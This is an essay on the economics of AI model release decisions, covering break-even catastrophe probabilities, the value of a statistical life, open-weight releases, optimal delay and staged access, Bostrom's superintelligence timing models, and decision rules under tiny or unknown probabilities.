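A company that wants to apply this reasoning to one model needs a price for small risks of death. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, so that one death is expected, and each would pay $100 to remove the danger. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. American agencies routinely use about $10 million or more when they set safety policy, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

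The benefit of a release is only the gain over models that people can already use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new flagship model would be worth $400 billion to its users before a rival caught up with it, and that they could have got $300 billion of that from existing models. The benefit B is then $100 billion. If the feared catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, at $10 million each, the loss L is $80 quadrillion, and

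p* ≈ $100 billion / $80 quadrillion = 1 in 800,000.

A risk of that size means 10,000 expected deaths. Häggström calculated that a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, which amounts to $80 billion at the same value of $10 million per death. By this reckoning, the release of GPT-5 could have justified such a risk only if the model was worth at least $80 billion more to the world than existing models.

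The sizes of the loss and the benefit are both open to dispute. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the cost of human extinction at roughly $540 trillion, the average of the world's wealth ($487 trillion) and Richard Posner's $600 trillion estimate, which valued a life at only $50,000. The table gives the break-even probability for three values of the loss and three of the benefit.

| Loss if everyone dies | Benefit of $10 billion | Benefit of $100 billion | Benefit of $1 trillion |
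|---|---|---|---|
| $540 trillion (the *Playbook*'s average) | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 540 |
| $8 quadrillion ($1 million a life) | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| $80 quadrillion ($10 million a life) | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

The answers differ by a factor of about 15,000. But the dollar value placed on a life doesn't matter if the benefit is also measured in lives. If a model would save 10,000 people by speeding up medical research, its break-even probability of catastrophe is 10,000 in eight billion, or 1 in 800,000, whether a life is valued at $1 million or $10 million.

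These figures are all for a catastrophe that kills everyone. An epidemic that killed a million people would be a loss of $10 trillion, so a benefit of $100 billion would justify a risk of about 1% if the epidemic were the only danger. For a real model with the same benefit, the total expected deaths from disasters of every size would have to stay below 10,000.

Even a release that passes this test may not be the best choice. Suppose a model is exactly at the limit, with an expected benefit and an expected harm of $100 billion each. Releasing it as it is would produce no expected net gain. If a $1 billion filter would halve the risk without making the model less useful, releasing it with the filter would produce an expected net gain of $49 billion.

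Jones makes the same kind of calculation for AI as a whole. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. In his main example, the world faces a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and safety spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy there is to spend 15.8% of national income on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

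When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of income. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. These results leave out future generations. He compares them with the roughly 4% of output that Americans gave up during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

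### Objections to adding up the value of lives

Eighty quadrillion dollars is more than 160 times the world's wealth, so nobody could pay it. This matters little when the probability of catastrophe is tiny, because the formula multiplies the sum by that probability. At 1 in 800,000, the risk costs each person $12.50, which most people in rich countries could afford. But avoiding a 4.9% chance of death would cost each person $490,000 at the same rate, and very few people have that much. A planner facing risks of several percent therefore needs something like Jones's welfare function instead of a fixed dollar value for each life.

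The $10 million is also an American figure. People in poorer countries would pay less for the same safety because they have less money. A company that used local values would count the death of a Nigerian as a much smaller loss than the death of an American, which most people would find repugnant. Using one value for everyone avoids this, but the benefits also need adjusting for wealth, since a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A tutoring model that reached millions of poor children might be worth far more than its users could pay for it.

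Adding up individual deaths also leaves out future generations, and it gives no value for a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their lives.

Some economists prefer not to convert lives into money. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory developing AI that would far surpass today's systems. In his main scenario, developing at full speed leads to a 75% chance that humanity permanently loses control. Starting with safety research and moving more slowly reduces this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of their AI services over five years. These figures cover a whole period of AI development. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately, and most people could choose between the two paths without putting a price on a life.

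Closer decisions are harder to make that way. Suppose a company could cut the extinction risk of a release from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 by spending $10 billion. In a world of 8 billion people, that would prevent 40,000 expected deaths, at $250,000 per death prevented. If the company could afford the money and still refused, it would be valuing a life at less than $250,000.

### A calculation for open-weight models

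Ryan Greenblatt (2025) published a calculation of this kind in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* He asked what would happen if companies let anyone download the weights of models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had recently announced that it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had this ability.

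He estimated that open models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if such models existed only behind good safeguards. The figure covers a whole class of open models rather than one release. Most of the deaths come from a small added chance of a severe pandemic. He put COVID-19's toll at about 30 million and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest must come from a larger increase, deadlier pandemics or other attacks.

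A commenter on the post compared the estimate with the toll of past epidemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023. At today's population, that would be about 2.4 million people a year, and the extra 100,000 deaths would raise it by about 4%.

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for it, publishing the weights would have to raise the world's output by about 0.1% to 1%, compared with offering the same models through a company's servers. He doubted that it would, so on these figures alone, publishing them does more harm than good.

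Yet Greenblatt concluded that releasing the weights was probably beneficial overall. Outside researchers can study and modify a model much more freely when they have its weights, and he expected this to help them make later, more powerful systems safer. He also thought that open models would make the public more aware of the dangers. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity that AI would kill at perhaps 20%, or 1.6 billion people. If open weights reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000, they would save 100,000 lives in expectation.

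This is the weakest part of Greenblatt's argument. No one can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, or even tell whether it is positive or negative, and he notes that open weights could also help outsiders build more capable models sooner. The answer also depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks AI is overall. Someone who shared the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 would expect about 30 million deaths, and open weights would have to prevent one in 300 of them to offset a single year's damage.

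Greenblatt did not campaign for publishing the weights. He described publishing them as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He also expected to change his mind about models that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half.

### From 4.9% to one in 800,000

Jones's cutoff for AI as a whole is about 39,000 times the break-even probability for the invented flagship model. Both put a similar value on life, so the gap comes mainly from the size of the benefits. Jones measures welfare in years of today's American consumption, taken here as $40,000 each. At γ = 2, each person stands to lose a future worth 325 years of consumption, or $13 million, and to gain 16.7 years, or about $670,000. In the flagship example, each person stands to lose $10 million and to gain an average of $12.50.

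A company could therefore use the 4.9% cutoff only if its model alone brought 10% growth that the world would otherwise never have. If the company argues instead that each release is a step towards such growth, it should count as a benefit only the growth that its own release brings forward, and count as a harm any dangerous successors that arrive sooner because of it.

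## Does the answer change if the choice is between releasing now and later?

A company with a finished flagship model can usually hold it back for a few months and then decide again, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The break-even probability compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, so releasing now can pass that test and still be worse than releasing later.

Delay gives the company time to strengthen its filters and correct faults in the model. People outside the company can also prepare, for example by repairing software that the model would help criminals attack. More testing may also show whether the model is dangerous. Meanwhile, users go without the benefits. Most can make up for the loss later, but delay does permanent harm if a patient dies while waiting for a new drug.

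### A three-month delay

Take again the invented flagship model that is worth $100 billion more to its users than existing models. Suppose that a rival will catch up in exactly a year, whatever the company does, and that the benefit arrives evenly over that year. Each three months of delay then costs $25 billion. Suppose also that releasing the model today carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and that every three months of safety work halves this risk. At $10 million a life, the results in billions of dollars are:

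| Release | Benefit | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After three months | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| After six months | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the model today is better than never releasing it, but waiting three months is better still. A second three-month delay would reduce expected harm by another $20 billion but cost $25 billion, so the company should release the model after the first delay.

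A delay is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the benefits lost by waiting. Here, the first three months of delay are worthwhile if the initial risk is above 1 in 1.6 million, half the break-even probability of 1 in 800,000.

The answer in this example depends heavily on the rival. If the model would keep its lead for a full year whenever it came out, a delay would only postpone the $100 billion. At an interest rate of 4% a year, postponing it by three months would cost about $1 billion, so the company should wait if the risk is above about 1 in 40 million.

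### Forty years against 1,400

The best-known analysis of delay, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is about when humanity should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its probabilities describe a single event that would determine the outcome of AI development as a whole, so they don't indicate how much risk is acceptable in an ordinary flagship release.

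Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

His first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

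(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97.1%. This is the break-even formula again, with a benefit of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

Jones's cutoff when γ was 2 or more was under 30%, even for an AI that doubled life expectancy. Bostrom's first limit is much higher mainly because he multiplies remaining life by 35 and counts a year in the distant future as much as next year.

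### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets humanity choose the launch date. Safety work shrinks the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks. His solution implies that humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to

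p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and p is 18.6%. Above that level, another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to ordinary deaths. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The figures in brackets discount future life at 3% a year.

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | Risk shrinks 10% a year | Risk shrinks 50% a year |
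|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None (none) | None (none) | 6.8 months (7.5 months) |
| 20% | None (none) | 8.1 months (2.6 years) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) |
| 50% | None (29 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) |
| 80% | 14.3 years (76 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Very slow safety progress can favour an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done. Discounting lengthens many of the delays, since it reduces the value of the extra centuries much more than that of the next few decades. But it can shorten them if life after the launch would be far better than life now, because an impatient person wants that better life to start soon.

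One simplification overstates the harm of short delays. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 200 million people will die in the next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, because most people alive today are young enough to have a low risk of dying. With that lower death rate, the risk at which the formula favors launching falls from 19% to about 6%. If the risk started at 20% and shrank by 10% a year, humanity should then wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

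### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety researchers to make much faster progress once a superintelligent system exists and they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready now, and safety work shrinks the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months), 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. If the initial risk is 5%, the best pause lasts 0.3 years. If it is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves the risk, to about 10%. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause before deploying it fully.

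Companies would find this advice hard to follow. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is for the leading developer to use up its own lead, since the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any current lead is only a few months, which is less than the 1.3 years in his example. A longer pause would need an agreement between rivals or a government order. He warns that such a pause could drive the work to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or become permanent. Jack Clark of Anthropic adds in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), that critics might compare a last-minute pause to catching a falling knife, because the timing has to be just right.

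Fixing the length of the pause in advance also means ignoring what researchers learn during it. In another version of the model, the system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Researchers test the system at intervals, and the chance that it fails a test equals its true risk at the time. A test before any safety work would lower the average risk to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed. Bostrom concludes that a developer should choose a rule for responding to test results instead of a launch date. The rule helps only if executives would hold back a system that failed.

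### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. An older model, published by Binder in 2021 and summarised in one of Bostrom's footnotes, shows how much this matters. Under this model, humanity should delay launching superintelligence until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background risk, which is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If a launch now has a 90% chance of going well and another year's work would raise this to 91%, the proportional improvement is about 1.1%, so the year is worth waiting if the background risk is lower than that.

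Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and shrinks by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Under Binder's rule, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is below 1%. Under Bostrom's model, the wait is eight months. The two formulas are almost the same, but Bostrom's counts individual deaths where Binder's counts the end of humanity. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, the death of one generation is not a loss if another replaces it.

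Most people care about both, and even a modest concern for future generations changes Bostrom's answer. In the same example, someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait almost 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he sees the interests of existing people as one part of a sensible moral view, not as the only correct standard, and that this part is worth working out separately. He also pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. That is true of most public spending, but it does not show that they would accept a large risk of having no future generations.

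### The 97% figure

A reader objected that two cases are equivalent in Bostrom's first model: a 97% chance that everyone dies, and a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, but it would at least leave survivors who could have children.

Bostrom answered that he had never offered 97% as an acceptable risk. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and it leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed among people. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

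This reply addresses the 97% figure but not the high risks that are still acceptable under his later models. For example, suppose quality of life doubles, the discount rate is 3%, and people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lifespans. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% a year, the best time to launch under these assumptions is when it is still 20.6%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's models measure people's wellbeing and ignore most of their preferences. He suspects that the average person would refuse a chance to live to 1,000 if it carried even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse, though he cites no survey. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but he expects that the wish to wait for the sake of grandchildren would roughly cancel out the wish to hurry for the sake of grandparents. Häggström replies that this still leaves out anyone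 who cares about people not yet born. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

He especially criticizes the restriction to existing people, which he thinks lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever someone attacks them. Bostrom does say that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but people can easily repeat his closing advice about harbours and berths without that warning.

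Longer lives might also come from ordinary medicine or from weaker and safer AI. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with the same risk of dying that they now face in less than ten years. He agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far. Critics wanted him to estimate the probability of such a breakthrough and include it in the main model. His shortest delays, like Jones's highest cutoffs, depend on the assumption that no safer route leads to longer lives.

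### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody makes the model safer in the meantime. Suppose publishing a model's weights would be worth $10 billion, but there is a 10% chance the model has a hidden ability that would cause $50 billion of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $5 billion. If the company could find out in three months whether the model has this ability, at a cost of $1 billion in lost benefits, it could publish only if the model is safe and expect to gain 0.9 × 9 = $8.1 billion. The extra $3.1 billion comes from being able to withhold a dangerous model, since the company cannot recall the weights once they are public.

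Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a whole economy. Each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that switched cannot go back. A planner who doesn't know whether a disaster is coming should therefore introduce the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest, even if the planner has no special dislike of risk. If every industry could switch back instantly, there would be no reason to wait once the new technology was more productive.

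In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial probability of a disaster at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot stop using it. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the probability that one is still to come to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology also does more damage. The example covers the spread of AI through the economy and disasters less severe than extinction.

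The example assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the conclusion can reverse if people discover harms only through real use. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if the adoption can be undone. A company that keeps its model in-house might wait months and learn little about how strangers would misuse it. The company may learn more from a small release that it can withdraw.

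### Giving defenders a head start

Staged access lets some people benefit from a model while others wait. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this for software security. Attackers must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. Defenders must find the same flaw, then write, test and send out a repair, which users take about nine weeks to install everywhere. AI speeds up most of these steps for both sides, but attackers have fewer of them.

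The model gives each step a weekly chance of success, which depends on the AI each side has. If the chance is 25%, for instance, the step takes four weeks on average. Adding up the steps for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, gives these averages for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos | Defenders send out a repair after | Attackers are ready after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
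| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving Mythos to both sides at once doubles the attackers' lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks, while giving it to defenders first puts them a week and a half ahead. With two flaws to repair, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release, from 0.34 to 0.27.

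Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80–95% of the simulations in which Landolt and colleagues varied the models' abilities. The length of the head start is much less certain. It fell to 12 weeks when there was only one flaw, and it depends on a penalty for delay that they had to assume. The weekly chances are also estimates, which GPT-5.1 made from published test results while playing five kinds of security expert.

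During the roughly two months that Anthropic actually allowed, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and repair 271 security flaws. Because the public version had filters, attackers did not gain the full ability that Landolt and colleagues assume, so a shorter head start may have been enough. Landolt and colleagues also warn that a company may choose too short a head start because it considers its own losses from waiting instead of society's.

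A head start helps only if defenders can use it. Software companies can repair a flaw in weeks, but hospitals could not prepare for a new epidemic that quickly. A head start also does little against loss of control, which could begin before any public release.

Where staged access works, it reduces the benefits lost by waiting. In the three-month example, suppose trusted partners could obtain $10 billion of the $25 billion in benefits otherwise lost with each quarter's delay. If their use added no risk, the best delay would rise from three months to six, and the net gain from $35 billion to $50 billion. Partner access would still be worthwhile if it added no more than $15 billion of expected harm over those six months, equivalent to an extinction risk of about 1 in 5 million.

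## Does expected value still work when everyone could die and the probability is unknown?

Multiplying a tiny probability of catastrophe by a huge loss can lead to absurd decisions. If nobody can say what the probability is, the expected loss can't be calculated. Both problems can arise in a release decision, but they need different solutions.

### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so he hands the wallet over.

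In Pascal's mugging, the mugger names the reward after hearing how likely the victim thinks it is to be delivered, and can always make it big enough. The trick works on anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be. It also works with threats, so somebody could demand that a company withhold a spelling checker because it has a one in 10³⁰ chance of destroying a civilisation that would otherwise have filled the galaxy. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger who wants a free pint in a pub doesn't need to claim magical powers, and relies instead on the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

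Pascal could have replied that keeping the wallet was just as likely to bring him an enormous reward, perhaps from another stranger who pays people for refusing muggers. The two chances would then cancel out. The same reply applies to the spelling checker, which is about as likely to save the galactic civilisation as to destroy it. The reply is much weaker for a model that has helped testers design a dangerous virus, because the company has evidence of a specific danger and would need equally good evidence of a life-saving effect to cancel it.

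### The devil's 50,000 offers

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that giving up expected value does not get rid of the problem. In its story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one good for 100 years with a probability of 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the number of years has 50,000 zeros, but the chance of getting them is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

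Every swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any rule for comparing gambles must be one of the following:

- A reckless rule prefers a tiny chance of some sufficiently large reward to any certain reward, however good.
- A timid rule sometimes turns down an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a very small drop in probability.
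- A non-transitive rule can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The same paradox applies to losses. A company with a reckless rule would give up any benefit to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers also call this attitude fanaticism, as in Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). A company with a timid rule would at some point refuse to shrink an enormous disaster to a tiny fraction of its size if that made the disaster very slightly more likely.

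Expected value is reckless if outcomes can get better or worse without limit. Setting a limit makes it timid, which is also a problem. Suppose a coin toss decides between ten billion years of happy life and an hour of misery, and those happy years are almost as good as any life could be. A timid rule may then forbid making the happy life 10⁷⁰ times as long if this adds one second to the misery.

The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for recklessness. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Every prize is finite, so a gambler who maximised expected value would give back whatever they won for another turn.

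*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post written in response to this paradox, argues that it is not irrational to set decision theory aside when it gives bad results, because humans managed without it for almost all of their history. This is reasonable, but a company that takes this view still has to know whether decision theory gives bad results for its own decision.

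### Counting people who do not exist yet

The expected loss depends heavily on whether future generations count. Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction covers only people alive now. He cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Using that number instead of today's population gives an expected loss of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10 billion lives.

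The break-even probability falls just as sharply. A release that saves 10,000 lives can justify an extinction risk of 1 in 800,000 if only living people count, but only one in a trillion if 10¹⁶ future people do. The limit stays very low even for someone unsure whether future people count. If they give that view a 1% chance of being right and multiply the future lives by that chance, 10¹⁴ lives are still at stake and the limit is 1 in 10 billion. Beckstead and Thomas describe the general problem that people who deal with moral uncertainty by taking expected values must act recklessly if they give a reckless theory any credence.

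Future people also belong on the benefit side. If a model lowered the risk of extinction from pandemics or war by one in a trillion, it would save 10,000 future lives in expectation. For someone who counts all 10¹⁶ future people, the release decision depends almost entirely on whether the model raises or lowers the total risk of extinction, but nobody can measure a change of one in a trillion or even tell its direction.

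Critics of counting future people say that someone who never exists cannot lose anything. Supporters answer that, on this view, a painless end to all births would hardly be a loss. Häggström notes that some of Bostrom's higher estimates of future lives, which include space settlement and digital minds, would turn even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ into trillions of expected deaths. Taking those figures literally would rule out even ordinary actions such as crossing a street.

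### Ignoring very small risks

One way to avoid these problems is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. A company might, for instance, ignore any risk below one in a million.

The main difficulty with ignoring outcomes below some cutoff probability is that the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the risk. Suppose the cutoff is 1 in 1 million and a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, which means 80,000 expected deaths. The risk counts in full if extinction is treated as a single outcome. But an analyst who divides it into 100 different ways it could happen, each with a 1 in 10 million chance, can ignore all of them and report no risk. Beckstead and Thomas consider the simple cutoff "fatally flawed" for this kind of reason, since how finely someone describes an outcome should not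 change its importance.

They describe a better version that ranks all outcomes from worst to best and then ignores those at each end, up to a total probability of one in a million. The 100 ways to extinction now count together, so nine-tenths of the risk remains in the calculation. But a 0.99-in-a-million chance of human extinction would still matter less than a 1.01-in-a-million chance that one person breaks an arm, because only the extinction risk falls below the cutoff.

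### A 1% risk is not Pascalian

The examples that make expected value look absurd involve probabilities of about 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻²¹ or 10⁻³⁰. A 1% risk is 100 trillion times as large as the chance that persuaded Pascal. Passengers don't need a theory of tiny probabilities to refuse a ride from Häggström's taxi driver, who told them it had a 1% chance of ending in a fatal crash. If a release had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 80 million living people, so the argument against it would not need to count future generations.

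A probability of one in a million, which Häggström places near Pascal's wager, is a less clear case. Yet people deal with risks of this size all the time. If eight billion people each separately faced a one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 would die, and governments would treat that as an ordinary safety problem. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction gives each person the same chance of dying, but it would almost certainly kill nobody and would otherwise kill everybody.

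Multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of deaths therefore seems reasonable at probabilities of one in a million or somewhat less, if the company counts only the people alive now. The Pascalian problems become serious when it counts 10¹⁶ or more future lives, because the decision can then depend on a one-in-a-trillion change in the risk. A company can avoid these problems and still treat extinction as worse than eight billion separate deaths. If it considered extinction 100 times as bad as those deaths, the highest acceptable probability of extinction for a release that saves 10,000 lives would be 1 in 80 million.

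### When the worst cases dominate the sum

Expected harm can also grow without limit if probability falls too slowly as disasters get worse. Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times as bad but only a fifth as likely. Each step then adds twice as much expected harm as the one before. If each step made the disaster a twentieth as likely, the additions would halve each time, and the total would never exceed twice the first addition. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when extreme events remain relatively likely.

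In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argues that ignorance itself creates fat tails. He imagines people who know that future economic growth follows a bell curve but have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. The true width may be much greater than they estimate, and allowing for this makes extreme outcomes far more likely than a curve with the estimated width implies. The probability of a collapse then falls only as a power of its size, while the harm rises exponentially.

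If consumption can fall all the way to zero, the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", people should then give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. More data does not help enough, because extreme events are too rare for anyone to learn their frequency.

A catastrophe cannot kill more people than exist. Weitzman included a limit of this sort, but found that the answer depended on where he set it. In one of his examples, a catastrophe that would end all life has a probability of 0.5%. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption, his formula implies that people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If avoiding it is worth 100 times consumption, which he considers a rough figure for one person's life, the result is 33%.

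In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat and near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. The second assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however unlikely it is to hit. Nordhaus also cited a proof that a firm upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity. He then studied falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found the tail thin enough that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion (γ) were at least about 4, higher than economists normally observe.

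These national disasters were mostly wars and commodity crashes, and every country survived them, so they provide little evidence about extinction. Both economists thought their argument might apply beyond climate change. Weitzman's list of comparable catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus's includes "robotic enslavement".

Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policy choice. If expected harm is infinite whether or not a company releases its model, comparing the two does not help it decide. He described a more practical check, using the example of building codes in an earthquake zone. Planners first calculate how far from the fault people should build, considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century. They then repeat the calculation, including earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years, and so on. If the safe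 distance soon stops changing, the most extreme cases do not matter. A company could do the same by adding ever rarer and deadlier scenarios to its estimate of expected harm. If the total keeps rising, the estimate depends on which scenario the company stops at.

### Deciding with only a range

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) thinks AI may be a case of uncertainty. He sees no basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

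Many economists reply that such uncertainty does not exist, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. On this view, a company that releases a model must think the risk is low enough. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, for example about cars and strangers, but that this is no reason to rely on the dogs' estimates.

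People who cannot name a probability can often still name a range, and sometimes a range is enough to decide whether to release the model. If the whole range lies below the break-even probability, the company can release the model. If the whole range lies above it, the expected harm of release exceeds the expected benefit. The decision is harder when the break-even probability falls inside the range.

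Suppose a new model might contribute to an epidemic that kills two million people, a loss of $20 trillion at $10 million a life. The company can say only that the probability is between one in a million and one in a hundred. Releasing the model now would bring benefits of $100 billion. Waiting three months would reduce those benefits by $25 billion and halve the risk. A limited release to vetted partners would bring benefits of $40 billion and carry a tenth of the risk. The table gives the results in billions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

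| Option | Net gain if the risk is one in a million | Net gain if the risk is one in a hundred | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −100 | 120 |
| Delay | 75 | −25 | 45 |
| Limited release | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under the maximin rule, the company chooses the option with the best worst-case result, which is the limited release because it gains $20 billion even at the highest risk. Under maximax, the optimist's rule, the company compares only the best results and releases the model to everyone now.

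Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is delay. Regret is how much less an option yields than the best option would have, given the true probability. If the company delays and the risk turns out to be one in a million, it has missed out on $25 billion. If the risk turns out to be one in a hundred, it is $45 billion worse off than with a limited release. The other options can all produce a larger regret.

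Oddly, under this rule, adding an option the company doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose it could also offer a stripped-down version worth $38 billion with no risk of catastrophe. The largest regret from delay would rise to $63 billion, because at the highest risk, delay would be that much worse than the safe version. The company would then switch from delay to the limited release, which has a largest regret of $60 billion.

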